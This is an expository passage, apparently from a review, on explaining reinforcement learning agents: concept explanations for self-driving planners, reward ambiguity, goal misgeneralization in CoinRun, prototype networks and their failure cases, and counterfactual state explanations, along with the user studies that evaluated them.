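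Supervisors grew more cautious, with good reason, and the explanation on the screen probably caused the change, since repeated safe stops would normally make a person more confident. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* draws the practical lesson that a driver who knows about such a fault could slow down or switch to manual driving sooner. However, the track tests did not measure how well drivers time a takeover and had no comparison group without the screen.

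A low reading also has several possible causes. Kenny and colleagues suggested in the 2024 version that the training data might contain too few cyclists, but in the 2026 paper they attribute the failure to the planner's configuration. The screen showed that something was missing, but identifying it took an engineering investigation.

The team presents these three situations as cases where the explanations helped. It does not report how many times the screen misled a driver, which would be useful to know given that most detections are wrong on average.

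### Testing the concepts with more people

The 2024 version of the paper supported the road tests with an online study of 120 people, who learned about the three situations and rated how much they agreed with the driver's original, mistaken belief. Those who had seen CW-Net's explanation agreed much less than those who had seen a generic one (3.37 compared with 5.46, p < 0.001). The participants did not have to predict anything, so this result shows only that people gave up a wrong belief after reading a different explanation.

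In one study from the 2026 paper, nine drivers and engineers from Motional and 30 members of the public watched replays of the three situations. They picked the most likely reason for the car's behaviour and predicted what it would do if something changed. Then they watched again with the explanation and answered the same questions. On a measure that combined their choices with their confidence, 8 of the 9 experts and 27 of the 30 members of the public understood the reason better the second time. People who improved on this measure also tended to make better predictions (p = 0.02 for the experts and p < 0.001 for the public).

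Everyone in that study saw the explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from watching the video twice. A larger study of 100 people had a control group, which saw placeholder text about the car's motion instead of CW-Net's concepts. The scenes came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a safety driver drove the car by hand while CW-Net ran in the background. Half of the scenes were surprising, for instance because the planner called for an unnecessary stop.

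Participants answered three kinds of question while each scene was paused. The table gives the results for surprising scenes. Cohen's d is the difference between the group averages, measured in standard deviations. The last column converts d into the chance that a random person from the CW-Net group outscores a random person from the control group, assuming normally distributed scores.

| Question | Cohen's d | Chance of a higher score |
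|---|---|---|
| What is the car taking into account? | 1.29 | 82% |
| Why is it doing that? | 1.00 | 76% |
| What would it do if something changed? | 0.61 | 67% |

The benefit is smaller when the answer to a question is less directly visible on the screen. A person who reads "close to pedestrian: 80%" can answer the first question with little thought, but has to reason about the car to answer the last. The effect on prediction was still significant, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.20 to 1.01. In unsurprising scenes, the explanations made no significant difference.

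This study gives stronger evidence about prediction than the study of automatically chosen prototypes, because participants had to say what the car would do after a specific change, which takes more than noticing that a scene looks odd. But they only watched replays, so the study did not test whether they would take control of the car at the right time.

Kenny and colleagues also did not test whether named concepts work better than examples. They compared CW-Net only with having no explanation, saying they knew of no other method of this kind for their type of planner. To compare the two approaches, researchers could show some drivers "approaching stopped vehicle: 72%" and others the most similar scene from the training data, then ask both groups what the car will do next.

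## What examples leave open about an agent's reasons

A clip or prototype shows a state and the agent's action, but the viewer has to infer the reason for the action. For example, a passenger in a self-driving car can correctly predict that it will brake at the next hairpin and still be wrong about why. If the passenger thinks the car responds to the curve but it actually responds to the painted kerb, the prediction will be right until the car reaches a hairpin without paint.

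### Goals that fit the same behaviour

The most natural reason to give for an action is a goal. Someone who watches clips and concludes that the car is trying to stay on the road is informally doing inverse reinforcement learning. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) describe the basic difficulty that many reward functions make the same policy optimal, so even knowing an agent's whole policy isn't enough to identify its reward function. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, since no action earns more than any other.

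Less trivial examples are easy to construct. Give every state s an arbitrary score Φ(s), with a score of zero at the end of a run, and change the reward for moving from s to s′ as follows:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over a whole run, the added terms cancel except for the first, so every action value in state s changes by the same amount, −Φ(s). If Φ is 30 just before the hairpin, the value of braking falls from 85 to 55 and the value of accelerating falls from 20 to −10. The car still brakes, and the gap between them is still 65, so HIGHLIGHTS would pick the same clips. A viewer who mistakes one reward for the other will still predict the car's actions correctly.

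Other ambiguities matter once circumstances change. The corridor robot takes the same ten actions whether it values the coffee 1.5c or 2.5c more than the charger, where c is the penalty for a step. If someone moves the charger from position 11 to position 12, the robot goes left from cell 7 only if the difference exceeds 2c. Clips from the old corridor can't show which way it will go from there, however many a viewer sees.

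*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) gives a general version of this remedy for agents whose objective includes an entropy bonus. Observers can resolve the ambiguity if they see how an agent acts under the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors γ. A proof can assume that the reward stays the same, but it is harder to know whether a trained network pursues the same goal in both environments.

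### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. A policy summary from those levels would show the agent dodging enemies and taking the coin, and most viewers would conclude that its goal is to reach the coin.

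The clips are just as consistent with an agent that wants to reach the end of the level. Bayes' rule shows why a longer summary would not help:

odds of "coin" against "end" after the clips = odds before × P(clips | coin) / P(clips | end).

In the training levels, both goals lead to the same runs. The fraction is therefore 1 no matter how many clips there are, and viewers keep their initial opinion.

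When Langosco and colleagues moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and carried on to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated this result with the coin in the middle of the level.

However, watching whether the agent gets the moved coin can be misleading, because the coin is often on the agent's way. In *CoinRun* (2023), a similarly trained agent collected it in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Someone watching four random clips would have about a one-in-eight chance of seeing the agent take the coin every time.

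Suppose an agent seeking the coin would get it in 95% of levels, and one ignoring it would pick it up by accident in 55%. A clip in which the agent takes the coin then raises the odds that it is seeking the coin by a factor of only 1.7, while a clip in which it runs past the coin lowers them by a factor of 9. The most useful levels for telling the two kinds of agent apart are those where the coin lies well off the direct route.

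"The end of the level" is also ambiguous, because the agent could be heading for the wall or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues tested the agent with a wall it could pass through. It reached the wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values when the agent was touching the wall, and whether a coin was present made no clear difference. The agent's value estimates and actions therefore fit different goals. A summary method that picks clips by these estimates could select moments that matter for reaching the wall, even though the agent is not trying to stop there.

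Other agents in the same study had goals that a viewer would be even less likely to guess. One that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another earned rewards only for opening chests, in mazes with twice as many chests as keys. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

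More varied training can prevent some of these errors. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the CoinRun agent's behaviour when the coin moved. The same variety would make training clips more informative, because the two goals would no longer always lead to the same runs. In a maze, however, where the goal appeared at random within a region of the upper right corner, the agent kept relying on location unless the region was quite large.

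An agent may also have no goal in any useful sense and have only memorised what to do in each place. Langosco and colleagues tested for this in a small grid where each accessible square was a possible goal. They compared the probability of a run under a mixture of goal-seeking policies with its probability under a mixture of policies without goals. The resulting probability of being goal-directed was 0.9999 for an agent that walked to the goal's old location, and 0.0674 for one that had memorised a route and got stuck from a new starting point. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so someone watching clips usually has to assume that the agent has a goal.

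### Reasons outside the picture

Some of ProtoX's Seaquest prototypes show the submarine firing at enemies that are not yet on the screen. Ragodos and colleagues acknowledge that ProtoX's explanations do not convey this anticipation to users.

A longer clip would make the shot look sensible by showing an enemy swim into the torpedo a moment later, but an agent that fired constantly would also hit some enemies that way. To tell whether the agent times its shots, a viewer would have to compare how often it fires just before an enemy arrives with how often it fires when none is coming.

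The agent receives only the last few frames, so something in them must trigger the shot, since an enemy that has not yet appeared cannot. The trigger might be the submarine's position or the pattern of earlier enemies. "It expects an enemy" describes the shot's purpose. An engineer could look for the trigger by changing one visible item at a time. Reward decomposition could help check the purpose by showing whether the agent values the shot for the points it earns from enemies.

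When an agent has a memory, the trigger may not be in the recent frames at all. Such an agent carries a vector h from one step to the next:

hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the action depends on hₜ,

where oₜ is the current frame. Suppose a robot sees a green or red sign at the entrance to a building. At a junction much later, it turns left if the sign was green and right if it was red. A prototype method that compares frames would treat the two visits to the junction as the same case. One that compares memory vectors could separate them, but it would show the viewer two identical pictures with opposite actions.

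An engineer could replay the junction after different earlier frames, or copy the memory vector from one run into the other and see whether the robot turns the other way. The first test would identify the sign as the cause, and the second would show that the information reached the junction through memory. Vamshi and Yang mention another approach, converting networks with memory into finite-state machines, which are diagrams of a limited number of memory states and the transitions between them. They object that the results can be hard to understand and that the methods work only for certain architectures.

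Language-model agents pose the same problem. Their state includes everything they have read so far, so a single turn from the middle of a run may omit the line that determined the next action.

### When the network and the viewer see different similarities

A prototype can mislead even if the picture contains everything relevant, because the network may match it on features that a person doesn't notice. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, tested this with ProtoPNet, the bird classifier that matches parts of pictures. Its explanations make sense to people only if the patches it scores as similar are the ones that look similar to a person. Hoffmann and colleagues found high scores for patches that look different to a person, and low scores for patches that look alike.

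In one experiment, researchers took a photograph in which the network had correctly matched a bird's head to a prototype of a head. To raise the similarity at the stomach and lower it at the head, they changed the pixels by at most 8/255 of their range, too little for a person to see. The network then matched the head prototype to the bird's stomach, in one case with a higher similarity than before. It still identified the species correctly, so the error in the explanation could not be detected from its accuracy.

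The other experiment used ordinary JPEG compression instead of specially designed noise. Hoffmann and colleagues heavily compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species, then gave the trained network compressed and uncompressed versions of the same test photographs from those species. The versions looked almost identical to a person, but the similarity scores dropped sharply for the uncompressed ones. The network had learned to use traces of the compression, which a picture of a matching beak does not show.

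A network trained to imitate an agent could pick up a similar clue. If someone recorded most of the braking with one camera and most of the accelerating with another, the network might match images partly by camera, while the viewer would see two bends in the road.

Chen and colleagues, who developed ProtoPNet, report that the patches closest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the heads of black-footed albatrosses. These patches show what usually accompanies a high score, but not which of their features produce it. Hoffmann and colleagues do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They found that adversarial training and data augmentation make the network more robust but somewhat less accurate.

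In some prototype networks, cropping or rotating a picture can also change which prototypes it matches. When Sinhamahapatra and colleagues cropped a photograph of a western grebe to its head, two of the three closest prototypes came from other species. When they rotated the photograph by 25 degrees, one of the closest was a patch of background from a picture of another species. The same changes did not affect the photograph's path through ProtoTree, a network that arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

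All these tests used image classifiers, but they would be easy to adapt to agents. An engineer could shift the frame slightly, change its brightness or hide the score display, then check whether the closest prototypes change while the action stays the same.

### The Mario agent that never jumps

To show that ProtoX can diagnose mistakes, Ragodos and colleagues trained a Mario agent that never jumps and always dies at the first Goomba, a small walking enemy. They then trained ProtoX on recordings of this agent and gave it a state in which Mario runs into the Goomba. The closest prototype came from the start of the game, where Mario runs along open ground.

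Ragodos and colleagues made an importance map by covering one patch of the prototype at a time. The map suggested that only the sky mattered to the match, and they concluded that the agent behaves badly because it looks only at the sky.

The map cannot support this conclusion, because it measures similarity inside ProtoX, which never had access to the agent's network. A second agent might detect every Goomba perfectly but be unable to jump because of a fault in its controls. Its recordings would be identical to those of an agent that cannot see Goombas. ProtoX, trained in the same way on either set, would produce the same prototype and map, so the explanation would attribute both agents' failures to the sky.

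Representing the Goomba would also do little to help ProtoX imitate the agent in these recordings, since the agent runs whether or not one is there. ProtoX's encoder learns to treat moments close together in time as similar, and Mario dies so early that every recorded moment is close to the start of the game. These features of the training could explain the choice of prototype without reference to what the agent sees.

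For contrast, Ragodos and colleagues gave the same state to a ProtoX trained on a good agent. The closest prototype showed Mario jumping to hit a brick and kill a Goomba, and the map highlighted the area around him. This suggests that ProtoX can identify relevant objects when the recorded actions depend on them. But each experiment used a single training run, so it is unclear whether another run would also have highlighted the sky.

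The map is best used as a hypothesis to test on the bad agent itself. An engineer could paint over the Goomba, then separately recolour the sky, and compare the agent's action probabilities before and after each change. These probabilities may shift even if the chosen action stays the same. The test requires running the agent, so an auditor with only recordings can't do it.

Importance maps need caution even when they come from the agent's own network. In *Reconstructing Actions To Explain Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) note that people may disagree about what a map means, and that other researchers' experiments have shown such interpretations to mislead. In Pac-Man, a map may highlight food that the agent could reach only after many steps. Chen, Wang and colleagues therefore use a fixed rule to turn each map into a predicted action, and count how often the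 agent takes it. This replaces people's impressions with a score, although two accounts of an agent could still predict the same actions.

### Removing and swapping prototypes

In a wrapper such as PW-Net, the prototypes help determine the action, so an engineer can test a prototype's effect by deleting it and recalculating the action. The same test works for an imitator's own choices. In the earlier ProtoX example with a pipe, a hole and open ground, deleting the pipe prototype would reduce the evidence for jumping from 22.3 to 6.7. The evidence for running would be only 0.9, so ProtoX would still jump without its closest match.

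Deletion only uses similarities and weights that the user can already see, so it does not reveal what makes two states similar. The engineer can learn more by swapping, which means replacing the state behind a prototype with another, recalculating the prototype's vector and leaving the rest of the wrapper unchanged.

For a "steer right" prototype that shows a right-hand bend, two replacements would be especially informative:

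| Replacement state | If similarity depends on the road | If similarity only restates the steering |
|---|---|---|
| A similar bend, but the agent is steering straight | The wrapper's actions hardly change | The wrapper's actions change |
| The car spinning on grass, with the agent steering fully right | The wrapper's actions change | The wrapper's actions hardly change |

Retraining the wrapper after the swap would spoil the test, because the transformation network could adapt to the new picture. Vamshi and Yang found that PW-Net earns a high reward even with crude stand-ins for hand-picked prototypes, but they trained the wrapper with those stand-ins in place, which limits what one can learn from the result.

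Even if similarity passes this test, the encoder remains unexplained. If every right-hand bend in the recordings has a painted kerb, swapping bends cannot show whether the encoder responds to the curve or the paint. Distinguishing them requires states where only one of them changes.

### Altering the state

Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, use a neural network to draw such states. They ask what small change to a game frame would make the agent take a different action a′. In one example from Space Invaders, where a ship shoots at rows of aliens, removing an enemy changes the action from "move left and shoot" to "move right". The method works as follows:

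1. An encoder turns the frame into a vector that describes the scene but contains as little information as possible about the agent's action.
2. A generator learns to redraw the frame from this vector and the agent's action probabilities.
3. The method takes a compressed version z₀ of the agent's own embedding and looks for a nearby point z where a′ is more likely. It does this by minimising ‖z − z₀‖² + log(1 − π(a′ | z)).
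4. The generator redraws the frame with the action probabilities from this new point.

Olson and colleagues tested these pictures with an agent that could not see its own ship. It scored about as well as a normal agent, and viewers could not tell which was flawed by watching them play. The 60 participants first watched a video of each agent. Half then saw altered frames, while the other half saw real frames, each chosen from 25 million as the closest one in which the agent acted differently.

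With altered frames, the share of people who identified the flawed agent rose from 57% to 90%. None of them had named the specific fault after the videos, even though the ship was one of only four options. After seeing the altered frames, 60% did. With real frames, the share who identified the flawed agent fell from 63% to 47%, though the drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.14).

This comparison matters for explanation by example because the real frames were exemplars. Even among 25 million frames, the closest one often differed in several ways, such as having extra aliens or showing a restarted game. In one pair for the flawed agent, the ship was in a different place, which hid the fault. The ship never moved in the altered frames for this agent, because its position did not influence the agent's choices.

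The method that produces the altered frames changes the agent's embedding and draws a matching picture, but it never runs the agent on that picture to check that the agent takes action a′. The pictures can also show impossible situations, such as a Seaquest frame with two submarines. Olson and colleagues used a different training setting for the flawed agent to make the changes easier to see, so its pictures may have stood out for reasons unrelated to the fault.

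Engineers who can edit the game can avoid these problems by moving a coin or repainting a kerb in the game itself and then running the agent. This is harder outside simulators. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) notes that researchers have so far applied counterfactual methods for reinforcement learning only in simplified environments such as grid worlds and Atari games.

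Other methods examine what came before or after the decision. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) generates an earlier state from which the agent would have taken the action the user wanted. In a study, this significantly improved participants' ability to identify what in the environment had caused a failure. Saulières counts six works that compare the agent's sequence of actions with one in which some actions differ. In one, the user proposes an action, the agent continues from there, and the explanation compares the resulting rewards. For the racing car, such a comparison could show that accelerating into the hairpin ends in a crash, which would explain why braking is a good idea but not what triggered the braking.

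### Predictions in new states

People can also test a proposed reason by using it to predict what the agent will do in new states. *Semifactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a study of explanations that show how a state could change without changing the agent's action. Participants saw nine examples, then predicted the agent's next action in other states without explanations. HIGHLIGHTS selected the states for both parts, which ensures that the questions concern important decisions, but different reasons could still predict the same actions. For example, if all the states came from ordinary CoinRun training levels, where the coin is at the end of the level, someone who thought the agent was seeking the coin would get the same score as someone who thought it was trying to reach the end.

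The test states therefore need to come from outside the agent's usual runs. *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a method by Frost and colleagues that guides agents into varied, unfamiliar states so that people can watch what they do there. Asking viewers to predict the agent's behavior before they see it would test their explanation of the agent.

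A wrong prediction does not always mean that the explanation was poor. Olson and colleagues decided against a prediction task partly because an earlier study had found that people given explanations sometimes predicted an agent's actions less accurately than random guessing. Agents can succeed in ways that people find unintuitive, and someone may understand what an agent responds to without being able to predict its exact next move.

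Simpler questions would reduce this difficulty. Passengers could predict only whether the car will brake, rather than choosing among all its controls, once at a hairpin with a plain kerb and once on a straight with a painted kerb. Someone who thinks the car responds to the curve should expect it to brake only at the hairpin, while someone who thinks it responds to the paint should expect it to brake only on the straight.
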